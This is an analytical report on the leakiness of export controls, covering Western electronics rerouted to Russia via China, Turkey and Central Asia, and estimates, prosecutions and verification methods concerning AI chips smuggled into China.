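Allies' cooperation with American controls was also mixed. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States extended its sanctions to European companies supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to fulfil their contracts anyway. But American pressure over Toshiba led Japan and Norway to tighten their controls. The outcomes probably differed because Toshiba had broken a rule its own government accepted, while the Europeans had never agreed to block the pipeline.

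Lind and Mastanduno expect controls on China to do worse than CoCom. Trade with the Soviet bloc made up at most 10% of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. No equivalent committee coordinates today's restrictions, so Chinese firms have stockpiled equipment after the United States announced controls but before its allies matched them. Chinese companies are also much better than Soviet ones at using and improving on foreign technology.

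That last difference makes leaks more dangerous, but it also makes preventing them more useful, because a country that would make good use of a machine loses more when it cannot get one. If the Soviet economy wasted much of what it acquired, CoCom's record may lead us to underestimate both the harm of a leak to China and the benefit of preventing it.

### Speed limits on computers

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of powerful computers and chips based on their speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). James Lewis writes in an article for CEPA, an American think tank, that officials constantly had to revise the limits because chips improved so quickly. Buyers could also get around the limits by combining several slower chips that could be exported freely. A 1999 television commercial joked about the rules by showing a Mac surrounded by tanks.

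The arithmetic is unforgiving when speeds double at a steady rate:

*years until ordinary machines reach the limit = doubling time × log₂(limit ÷ their speed today)*

Suppose an export limit is set at 16 times the speed of an ordinary computer, and speeds double every two years. Ordinary computers will reach the limit after four doublings, or eight years. Doubling the limit adds only two years. Once ordinary computers reach the limit, officials must either raise it or require licences for ordinary office equipment.

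Limits on AI chips face the same problems. The United States had to tighten its first limits within about a year to cover the slower chips Nvidia made for China. Buyers can also make up for slower chips by using more of them. Lind and Mastanduno quote an expert's estimate that a Chinese firm might need 3,000 or more of Nvidia's H800 chips to match 1,000 of the restricted H100s. Training a model this way is still possible, but it costs more and uses more energy.

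A fixed limit can still preserve a lead for a while. As the best chips improve, a buyer who can get only chips below the old limit falls further behind. The lead lasts until suppliers outside the control can make chips above the limit. After that, the limit mostly costs American companies sales. Lewis argues that the 1990s controls also encouraged China to build its own chip industry and that the AI controls will do the same, though he does not estimate how fast that industry would have grown without the 1990s controls.

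The right limit on chip speed therefore depends on its purpose. To keep a lead, officials could set the limit at a fraction of the best available chip's speed and raise it as chips improve. To deny a particular military use, they would have to hold the limit at the speed that use requires, and the control would stop working once ordinary chips, alone or combined, could reach that speed.

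## How have Western electronics kept reaching Russia since 2022?

Western electronics still reach Russia because trading companies outside the export bans, chiefly in China, Hong Kong and Turkey, buy them and sell them on. The bans imposed after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 cut its imports of the affected goods by about a quarter, by the most detailed estimate, and made many of them more expensive. But Russian arms makers seem to have kept getting the components they needed most. Researchers can measure this trade unusually well because they have detailed Russian customs records up to the end of 2023.

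### Bans, a shared list and a threat to banks

The European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and their allies banned a wide range of exports to Russia within weeks of the invasion, and later added more. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) calculates that the bans covered 36% of Russia's pre-war imports by value. The EU's list of banned goods closely matched Britain's but had little in common with Canada's or Taiwan's.

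The main members of this coalition also share a list of "common high priority" (CHP) items, the goods that matter most to Russian weapons production. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026), a quarterly series from the Kyiv School of Economics, describes 50 types of goods in six tiers. Integrated circuits are in the top tier because Russia does not make the ones it needs and few other countries do. Lower tiers include navigation equipment, bearings, optical parts and computer-controlled machine tools. The list uses the six-digit product codes that customs services share, so a bank clerk can check an invoice against it without knowing what the part does.

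In December 2023 the United States began targeting the banks that handle payments for the electronics. Executive Order 14114 lets it sanction foreign banks for transactions involving Russia's military industry. Debevoise's *Executive Order Creates New Secondary Sanctions Risks for Non-U.S. Financial Institutions* (2024) explains that the order covers conduct wholly outside the United States, including indirect dealings through a customer. A bank in Istanbul or Shanghai therefore has to consider whether it could lose access to dollars by handling a Russian payment.

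### Goods that vanished on the way to Central Asia

Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods can cross between them with few checks. *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) studies EU and British exports to these three countries from 2017 to 2023. It combines three comparisons: exports before and after the bans, exports of sanctioned goods and other goods, and exports to these countries and to the rest of the world.

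Each comparison rules out an innocent explanation for the rise in exports. Suppose exports of ordinary goods to Kazakhstan rise by 30% because its economy is growing, while exports of sanctioned goods rise by 60%. The extra rise is about 23% (1.6 ÷ 1.3). Chupilkin and colleagues then subtract any similar gap in exports to the rest of the world. They found an extra rise of 20% to 45%, depending on the type of sanctioned goods. The new routes appeared within two to four months of the bans.

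Many of the goods sent to the three countries never arrived. Freight from Europe to Central Asia can cross Russia, and the EU at first allowed sanctioned goods to take that route. Chupilkin and colleagues compared Europe's recorded exports with the three countries' recorded imports and found that goods lost in transit made up about half of the abnormal increase.

Brookings, an American think tank, describes the export boom to Central Asia and the Caucasus as far too large for local demand, but acknowledges that the evidence is circumstantial. Chupilkin and colleagues estimate that extra exports to the three countries, including the goods that vanished, replaced only about 10% of the lost direct exports of sanctioned goods to Russia. A later version of the study, *The Eurasian Roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2025), reports that the share exceeded 50% for many individual products.

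This method is much less useful for Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Hong Kong. They import so many electronics for other purposes that a diverted shipment hardly shows in the totals.

### How much of the lost trade Russia replaced

Egorov and colleagues could study all the routes together because Russian customs records list both the country that shipped an item and the country that made it. They compared imports of each banned product, such as one type of machine part from Germany, with imports of the same product from countries that had not banned it and with imports of other German goods. Banned imports fell by 55% on average relative to the others, and the gap reached 72% by the end of 2023.

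Over the same period, Russia's imports of sanctioned products from ten friendlier places, including China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the Emirates, rose by 138%. About two-thirds of that increase came from goods made in countries that had imposed bans, while the friendlier places' own products contributed little.

Russia's imports of sanctioned products from all suppliers fell by 27% relative to other products in the same broad categories, so Russia had replaced roughly half of what it lost. A stricter comparison, based on the month a government first banned each product, showed a fall of about 18%. Chupilkin and colleagues' figure of 10% is much lower than half because it covers only European goods sent through three small economies.

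The remaining 73% is not a leak rate, because it includes legal substitutes from China and elsewhere.

Company accounts suggest that the shortfall in imports was real. Firms that had imported the banned goods before the war lost about 14% of their revenue compared with similar firms, and those with military contracts did no better. These losses would be hard to explain if large unrecorded shipments had replaced the missing imports.

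### Did arms makers run short?

The bans did less to restrict the parts that mattered most. Egorov and colleagues found no significant fall in imports of components that Ukrainian military intelligence had identified as critical to Russian weapons. The value of these imports may even have risen. Surging wartime demand could hide some effect of the bans, but Russia clearly could still get the parts.

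Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) found a similar result for the priority list in *Working Around Sanctions*. They calculated how far imports from other countries made up for the fall in imports from countries that imposed the bans. If imports from the banning countries fell by 100 tonnes and imports from other countries rose by 120, the compensation rate would be 120%. Between 2021 and 2023, the rate was at least 100% for 73% of priority products, but for only 37% of all sanctioned products. EconPol (2024), a European research network, found that in 2023 Russia obtained priority goods at between 60% and 170% of 2021 levels.

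By contrast, Risinger and Hilgenstock, whose data run to late 2025, found that the value of Russia's total imports of priority goods fell by more than half for an extended period and did not return to pre-war levels.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. If 27 products out of 100 had accounted for most of the spending, Russia could fully replace the other 73, cheaper products and still spend half as much overall. The sources also differ. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade data in 2022, so the Kyiv researchers rely on what exporters report, and exporters have reasons to hide these sales. In the April edition of the same series, Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026) acknowledge that exporters' reports miss a meaningful amount of trade and that China and Hong Kong appear to be important sources of the gap. The Emirates, which supplied about 5% of Russia's priority goods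 in 2023, publish no product-level figures. The true fall is therefore probably smaller than the tracker's figure.

### China as maker and as route

China supplied 25% to 30% of Russia's priority goods before the war. It now supplies 75% to 85%, according to Risinger and Hilgenstock, and manufactures many of the products itself. In 2021 Russia bought static converters, which change electricity from one form to another, about equally from China and the coalition. By 2025, 95% of recorded converter exports to Russia came from China. China has also replaced Western suppliers of computer-controlled machine tools, the only tier of the priority list in which Russia's imports have grown.

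Chinese factories have not replaced Western processors and other integrated circuits in the same way. Hong Kong took over much of the trade in these chips, and Risinger and Hilgenstock suspect that most of them are still coalition-made. Recorded deliveries of top-tier circuits from Hong Kong hardly make up for what Dutch suppliers alone used to send. The bans seem to have reduced supply most for goods that China could pass on but not make.

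For bearings and optical parts, by contrast, Russia replaced much of its Western supply with imports from Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand, and total imports in that tier probably fell little.

### What the detour costs

Estimates of the extra price Russia pays vary widely because researchers use different comparisons. Risinger and Hilgenstock estimate that Russian buyers paid about four times as much as China's other customers for priority goods from China in 2025, a mark-up of about 300%. Russia's mark-up over the world price was below 50% for most of the war.

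Both figures could be true even if Russia bought everything from China. Suppose a Chinese part costs Russian buyers $4 and other customers $1, while the average world price, which includes better Western models, is $3. Russian buyers would then pay 300% more than China's other customers but only 33% more than the world average.

The bans did not cause the whole 300%, since Russia already paid China a premium in 2021. Russian companies may also have ordered more expensive models or smaller quantities. Studies that compare price changes for sanctioned and other goods give a better estimate of the bans' effect. Simola's review of these studies, *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia* (2026), reports that prices of sanctioned goods from China rose 40% to 60% more than those of other products, while prices from Central Asia doubled. Emlinger and Lefebvre estimate that prices of priority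 goods rose by 122%. They attribute the general rise in Russia's import prices mainly to sellers' higher margins, and less to transport and insurance.

Rising prices can make trade figures misleading. The Moscow Times (2026), citing Bank of Finland research, reports that Russia's imports of Chinese ball bearings rose 76% in dollar value but fell 13% in number, so each bearing cost about twice as much. Turkish sellers charged Russian buyers 25% to 55% more than customers elsewhere. *Trading around Geopolitics* (Corsetti, Demir and Javorcik, 2026) found that Turkish exporters also moved towards payment in advance and invoices in lira.

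Egorov and colleagues, by contrast, found no extra rise in the price per kilogram of sanctioned goods as a whole. A switch to lower-quality products could explain this. Emlinger and Lefebvre calculate that before the invasion, imports from countries that later imposed bans cost 78% more on average than imports of the same products from elsewhere. A Russian factory could pay far more for a Chinese part than it cost before the invasion and still spend no more per kilogram, because the part replaces a better, more expensive Western one.

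### From the factory to the missile

Weapons recovered in Ukraine show which parts Russian arms makers chose to use. A 2023 study, summarised by the analysis website Re: Russia, found American and European components in practically all types of modern Russian weapons. Most were chips and transistors, but even ordinary parts such as voltage regulators and capacitors were hard to replace. A January 2024 report by the Kyiv School of Economics, summarised by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, found that companies based in coalition countries had produced almost all the foreign components recovered from the battlefield. Most of these components came from factories outside those countries and reached Russia through distributors in places such as China, Hong Kong and Turkey.

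Russia stockpiled Western chips before the bans, so finding one in a missile does not prove that anyone evaded them. Russian imports of top-tier circuits from the Netherlands rose from about $20 million a month in 2021 to $63 million in December of that year. A production date after February 2022 would rule out pre-war stock. Pre-war stock also becomes a less likely explanation the longer the war lasts, and Risinger and Hilgenstock note that Ukrainian authorities were still regularly finding controlled Western components in 2026.

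An invented sale, based on the routes these studies describe, shows why the trade is hard to stop:

1. An American company designs a controller chip and has it made in Malaysia.
2. A distributor in Hong Kong buys 50,000 of them for its regular customers.
3. A shell company, registered a few months earlier, orders 5,000 from the distributor and says they are for washing machines.
4. The shell company sells the chips to a Russian importer, which pays in advance through a bank in a third country.
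5. The importer resells them to a missile factory.

The American company has sold nothing to Russia and may never learn the shell company's name. The sale would go through unless the distributor questioned a plausible order or the bank asked what the payment was for. Russian customs would record Hong Kong as the shipper and Malaysia, which has not joined the bans, as the country of origin. Egorov and colleagues' two-thirds figure would therefore exclude this chip. If the factory and the shipper were both in China, the chip would count as a Chinese substitute. Their figure may understate how much of the rerouted trade involves Western companies' products.

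### What slowed the trade, and for how long

The EU's restrictions on transit through Russia had some effect. It banned the transit of dual-use goods in February 2023 and extended the ban to industrial goods in June. Chupilkin and colleagues found that the amount of dual-use goods lost in transit then declined somewhat compared with other goods.

Turkey reportedly stopped shipping sanctioned foreign goods to Russia on 1 March 2023, according to Geopolitical Futures' *Daily Memo*. But GZERO Media reports that Turkey exported $158 million of priority goods to Russia and five other former Soviet countries in the first nine months of 2023, three times as much as in the same period of 2022. The five countries' import records did not match Turkey's export records, which suggests that some of the goods went straight to Russia.

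The threat to banks seems to have had a stronger effect. Cleary Gottlieb, an American law firm, cites reports that banks in Turkey, China, the Emirates and Central Asia began delaying or refusing Russian payments after the December 2023 order. EconPol found that by August 2024 payment problems were holding down Russia's imports despite strong demand at home. Chupilkin and colleagues had already noticed that rerouting was less common for products whose sellers usually depend on bank finance.

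India is the sharpest example. In 2023 it sold Russia between $1 million and $10 million a month of one tier of priority goods, which includes electronic components and cameras. Sales reached $137 million in August 2024. A senior US Treasury official had reportedly warned Indian banks in July, and in September sales fell to $7 million. Risinger and colleagues mainly credit the American threat, though they think efforts to balance trade between India and Russia also played a part. If the warning was the cause, it ended the surge but left sales at about their 2023 level.

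Malaysia's sales of bearings and similar parts to Russia peaked at $20 million in August 2024 and stayed below $1 million a month for most of 2025. But other routes have reopened or grown. bne IntelliNews describes a report that shipments of some priority goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan rose in 2025. China remained the main supplier throughout, and its mark-up did not jump immediately after the bank order. Pressure on banks has therefore closed some routes for months or longer without cutting off supplies from China.

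The effect of the shared product list is harder to isolate. It helps banks and customs officers see which shipments to question, but sellers can put a false product code on the paperwork. For example, the EU bans some X-ray machines but exempts those for dentists, so a seller could declare a banned machine as a dental one. Simola argues for banning more products so that sellers have fewer permitted codes to use, and notes that 40% of the EU's pre-war trade with Russia is still free of sanctions. Chupilkin and colleagues found only weak evidence of mislabelled products, which suggests that false destinations have mattered more than false product codes.

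### How AI chips differ

Many of the electronics in Russian weapons are cheap and small, and manufacturers sell them by the million. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and work together in large servers. If a cruise missile needs 50 chips at $10 each, paying four times the normal price adds a trivial $1,500 to its cost. The same mark-up would add $900 million to the cost of a data centre with 10,000 AI chips at $30,000 each.

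The number of chips needed also matters. Fifty thousand small chips would equip a thousand such missiles and could travel in a few boxes, while the same number of AI chips would fill only five such data centres. Diverted AI chips should also be easier to notice in sales figures, because China's demand for them is a large part of the world market. Russia took an almost negligible share of the coalition's exports of priority goods even before the war, according to Risinger and colleagues.

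Some of these differences favour smugglers. One AI server is worth more than a whole shipment of capacitors, so a smuggler can afford to spend far more on hiding or disguising it. China also has more money than Russia and a much larger electronics industry. But Russia could get both substitutes and rerouted Western goods from China, while no comparable industrial power outside the controls can supply China with advanced AI chips.

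## How many restricted AI chips reach China, and by what routes?

Smugglers probably moved several hundred thousand restricted AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The most detailed estimate is 466,000, but the true number could be less than half or more than twice that. In the largest documented cases, a company in Southeast Asia ordered servers that it said were for its own use, then allegedly sent them to China. Several governments are now prosecuting the people involved. Checks after delivery remain weak, and prosecutors in the biggest case say the smugglers passed one by filling a warehouse with fake servers.

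### Estimates for 2024 and 2025

Later estimates build on one by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its model multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell, using press reports for both. The researchers also looked at online listings. Those that gave the seller's stock averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for separate cards, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. The researchers called these data patchy and probably unreliable, since sellers can list chips they don't have.

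The best-known figure for 2025 comes from the Financial Times, which reported that $1 billion of Nvidia chips entered China in the three months after the United States tightened its controls in April. The newspaper relied on sales contracts, company documents and people with direct knowledge of the deals, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. The chips included the B200, part of Nvidia's newest generation at the time, which had never been legal to sell to China.

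Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines evidence from both ends of the trade. Epoch AI, a research group, counts computing power in "H100-equivalents". By its figures, a B200 counts as about two and a half H100s and an older A100 as about a third of one. It estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It also converted the other estimates to the same unit:

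| Estimate | Period | Chips | Range | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | 103,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000–440,000 | 159,000 |
| Financial Times | Three months of 2025 | About 24,000 | None | 44,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 123,000–388,000 | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 110,000–751,000 | 480,000 |

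The ChinaTalk estimate, by the analyst Aqib Zakaria, took the think tank's 2024 figure as its starting point, so the two are not independent.

Epoch AI's first method starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing or left for China. In simplified form:

*smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that really arrived ÷ share of smuggling that anyone detects*

The allegations add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. If half of these, 150,000, really arrived and investigators detect 80% of smuggling, the true total is about 190,000. At a detection rate of 25% it is 600,000, and at 10% it is 1.5 million. Epoch AI considers all of these detection rates plausible. Its central value of 25% draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips.

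The second method counts sellers in China, as the think tank did. Epoch AI assumed that there were between 38 and 150 of them in 2024, that each sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and that about 82% of smuggled chips passed through such sellers. With values near the middle of those ranges, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each would imply about 146,000 smuggled chips. The Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors in July 2024, but its reporters spoke to only 25 of them. The New York Times found nearly 100 shops a month later, and its reporters spoke to only 11.

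Over the two years, the first method gives a central estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the methods both use some of the same press reports, and the ranges are so wide that they would overlap even if one method were badly wrong.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smuggling has grown faster than enforcement. By Epoch AI's central estimates, the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds from 2024 to 2025, while their combined computing power tripled because smugglers switched to better chips. Both increases are uncertain, since the ranges for the two years overlap. The controls themselves may have caused part of the rise, because the halt to H20 sales in April 2025 gave Chinese buyers more reason to use the black market.

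### Evidence from trade records

Customs data provide a check that doesn't rely on prosecutions or sellers' claims. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Selling these chips in China breaks American law but not Chinese law, so importers in China have less reason to hide them than exporters in Malaysia do.

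The $3.2 billion gap would represent about 100,000 chips if it consisted entirely of AI servers at the prices in the Super Micro case. That is a little over a fifth of Epoch AI's total for the two years, which is a plausible share for one route among several. But some of the servers may have contained no restricted chips, and customs offices often classify or record the same shipment differently.

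Researchers who trace individual transactions have found far less. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026 as part of larger contracts. These records show that the trade exists and that buyers with ties to China's defence industry take part, but they cover less than 1% of the value of the Malaysian gap.

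A more recent report suggests the estimates may be too low. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, cites an account by the news site The Information that a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China, worth at least $7.5 billion. That would be about half of Epoch AI's total for 2024 and 2025. The figure comes from two people who know the former executive, and it is unclear how much of it overlaps with cases already in that total.

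Calculating a leak rate from any of these numbers requires a guess at how many chips China would have bought without the controls. Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents was roughly 3% of the world's AI computing power, which implies a world total of about 22 million. The leak rate was 15% if China would otherwise have bought a fifth of that total, and 30% if it would have bought a tenth. Smuggling was a major source of foreign chips for China in either case. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China legally bought about 460,000 H100-equivalents from foreign suppliers.

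All these estimates stop at the end of 2025. Since then, the United States has allowed licensed sales of the H200, but these have probably not replaced much of the illegal trade. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) calculated that the new rule could permit up to a million chips. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under it by November 2026. The newer B200 and B300 also remain banned.

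### What a count of court cases can show

Court cases are the best evidence of how smugglers work, because investigators can seize messages, invoices and video recordings that no outside researcher would see. Once they catch a repeat offender, they can also reconstruct earlier shipments that nobody noticed at the time.

The cases are much weaker evidence of quantity. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says in an interview in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that the ten or more known schemes set a minimum for the total. Epoch AI more cautiously says that the sum of the allegations is neither a minimum nor a maximum. Most smuggling probably goes undetected, but courts have not yet tested most of the allegations, and some of the missing chips may never have reached China.

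Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for about 250,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list. Nvidia has since said it located substantially all of Megaspeed's chips. If that is right, the list's total falls by about 40%. Epoch AI's final estimate would fall by less, because its model had already allowed for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China.

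A rise in prosecutions also doesn't reliably show that smuggling is rising. Prosecutors say the Super Micro scheme began around October 2023, but they did not announce charges until March 2026. Today's cases therefore mostly reflect smuggling from two or three years ago, and their number depends on how many investigators are looking for it.

### The Super Micro case

Super Micro is a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarises the indictment of three men: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the company, Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. According to the prosecutors, the scheme worked like this:

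1. Liaw and Chang had executives of a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, order servers as if for its own use.
2. The defendants and the company's executives prepared false documents to persuade Super Micro's compliance staff that Company-1 was the end user.
3. Super Micro shipped the servers, many of which it had assembled in the United States, to its Taiwan facilities and then to Company-1.
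4. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The indictment alleges that most of them went to China, but it gives a dollar value only for those sent between late April and mid-May 2025, which were worth at least $510 million.

Super Micro's compliance team became suspicious and, as the orders grew, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as though Company-1 had enough data-centre space.

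In August 2025 the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors say the inspectors were looking at non-working dummies that stood in for machines already in China. They also allege in the indictment that one auditor was away, staying with a buyer. AI servers of this kind usually hold eight chips, so 2,107 real ones would have contained about 17,000, roughly a fifth of the number Epoch AI attributes to the whole scheme.

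Some of the same dummies allegedly reappeared at a Commerce Department inspection that December. A surveillance camera recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto them. Prosecutors say Sun posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm during the inspection and answered officials' questions.

Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and obstruct justice, as AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports. EconoTimes dates his plea agreement to 12 November and says it requires him to testify if prosecutors ask. A court will sentence him in September 2027. His plea does not prove that the other two are guilty. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, while Chang remains at large. Prosecutors have not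 charged Super Micro or Nvidia.

A simple check on whether the buyer had enough power to run the servers might have exposed the scheme much earlier, because a buyer can forge a lease more easily than it can hide the lack of such a large power supply. Press reports identify the buyer as OBON, a company in Bangkok. Grunewald points out that $2.5 billion of servers would need more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and that all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

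### Other prosecutions

The remaining cases are smaller, but most follow a similar pattern:

| Case | Alleged route | Quantity | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampa | A property company with no completed deals bought the chips, which went through Thailand and Malaysia | 400 A100s shipped; agents stopped ten supercomputers and 50 H200s | Prosecutors' account |
| Houston | A US warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with those of an invented brand | 1,776 H100s through one company, Hao Global | A plea deal covers the chips; the relabelling is alleged |
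| Los Angeles | Freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia | About 1,600 chips | Alleged |
| Earthmade Computer, California | False end-user papers; Malaysia and Singapore | More than $300 million of servers | Alleged; owner arrested in October 2026 |
| Aperia, Singapore | A cloud company in Nvidia's partner programme | About 10,000 chips | Alleged; chief executive pleaded not guilty |
| Keelung, Taiwan | Nine people, whom prosecutors indicted in August 2026 | 74 of 130 B300 servers reached China | Alleged |

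The details of the Tampa shipments come from Fortune (2026). The details of the Earthmade case come from *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026). EconoTimes counts 14 defendants in five American cases. Some defendants have pleaded guilty and courts have issued judgments, but in one case a judge excluded key evidence.

In the Los Angeles case, the papers looked valid when the goods left the United States because exports to Malaysia and Singapore did not need licences at the time. The smugglers only had to send the goods on from a place that nobody was checking, without having to get past an export official. Arms brokers in the 1990s needed a signed end-user certificate from a friendly government to divert weapons in the same way.

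Less is known about what happens to the chips inside China. Grunewald describes financing documents suggesting that an online liquor retailer's subsidiary sold banned Nvidia servers to a company that distributes drones, and that this company now rents them to Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer of language models. The developer disputes these documents.

### What did Nvidia know?

Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that, under American law, Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what later resellers do unless they know that a reseller intends to divert the chips. A company that sees suspicious signs must ask questions and may not deliberately avoid the answers. This standard is hard to apply because Nvidia sells through server makers and a few big distributors, which sell to many small resellers around the world.

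Megaspeed is the hardest case for Nvidia because it was a large, known customer. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, and Nvidia made it an official cloud partner. Reporters who visited its Singapore office in 2025 found two employees. Nvidia audited the company late that year at the US government's request and found about 86,000 chips, but could not locate the other 50,000.

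Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified substantially all of them, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had counted every one. But of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia told officials it had visited, two said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. It rented chips to Chinese companies over a network, which was generally legal, so its large orders and Chinese connections did not by themselves prove smuggling.

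Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of chips being diverted. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that machines were being smuggled, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules. Both parts of his testimony could be true, since others can smuggle Nvidia's products without Nvidia breaking the law. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, asks whether companies like Nvidia can be trusted without constant oversight, and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren accuses Huang of putting profits ahead of national security.

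Nvidia's incentives suggest how hard it was likely to check where its chips went, though they don't show what it knew. It earns the same from a chip whether or not the buyer sends it to China. Refusing an order costs Nvidia little when chips are scarce, because another customer will take them, but it loses a sale when they are plentiful. Arms exporters with valid paperwork had similar reasons not to ask where their weapons were going. Recent scrutiny has changed Nvidia's incentives somewhat, and in November 2026 the company said it would appoint a compliance officer who reports to Huang and the board.

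### Licences for five more countries

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, which closes the gap that the Los Angeles defendants allegedly used. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule also covers transfers within those countries. It exempts buyers if they or their parent company are headquartered in the United States, though the exporter must report such sales. Sales to companies like Megaspeed or OBON would therefore need a licence, while sales to an American cloud company building a data centre in the same country would not.

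This moves the first check from after delivery to before shipment, when officials can still refuse. It also means a smuggler has to lie to the government in an application, which is easier to prosecute than a vague promise to a distributor. The main weakness is that officials must judge the buyer from documents, which the Super Micro defendants allegedly produced easily.

Smugglers may also shift to other countries, as traders did when routes into Russia closed. India, which C4ADS identified as a route, is not among the five countries. The exemption for American buyers also carries risk, because the Tampa and Houston cases both involved companies in the United States.

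Under American pressure, Malaysia had already begun in 2025 to require permits for shipments of American AI chips. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports that in June 2026 officers stopped 72 servers declared as computer components. In October they intercepted another falsely declared consignment, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Together the seizures were worth about US$25 million (the Straits Times figure is in Singapore dollars), less than 1% of the gap in the two countries' trade records for 2024 and 2025.

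The new licences give Malaysia a stronger reason to help curb chip smuggling, but they also hurt its legitimate industry. Days before the rule appeared, bankers said that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). If Malaysia concludes that cooperation won't restore its access to chips, it may put less effort into finding smuggled ones.

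### Who does the checking?

BIS must now assess these licences as well as investigate smuggling. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the agency in 2027, less than the value of the servers that allegedly went from Super Micro to China in about three weeks. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) makes a similar comparison between the cases and the agency's budget.

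More money would help, but Avellar and Grunewald think even this increase would leave BIS short of staff and modern technology. They favour checks that exporters or accredited private auditors could do, because these need fewer new officials. No accreditation system exists yet, and the Super Micro case shows why one would matter, since a private check there allegedly involved a friendly auditor.

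American investigators have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments they considered risky, according to a Reuters report recounted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). This works for a few suspicious shipments, but a tracker in the packaging stops being useful once someone repacks the server, as the logistics firm in the Super Micro case allegedly did.

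### Asking the chip where it is

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require a way of checking the location of exported AI chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* presents it as an answer to BIS's limited resources. CSET's researchers compared several methods and concluded that only physical inspections and "ping-based" checks, which time a signal to the chip and back, are currently good enough. In their simulations of more than ten million scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings.

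In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Since no signal can travel faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. A dummy server would fail this test, even with convincing stickers, because it has no key.

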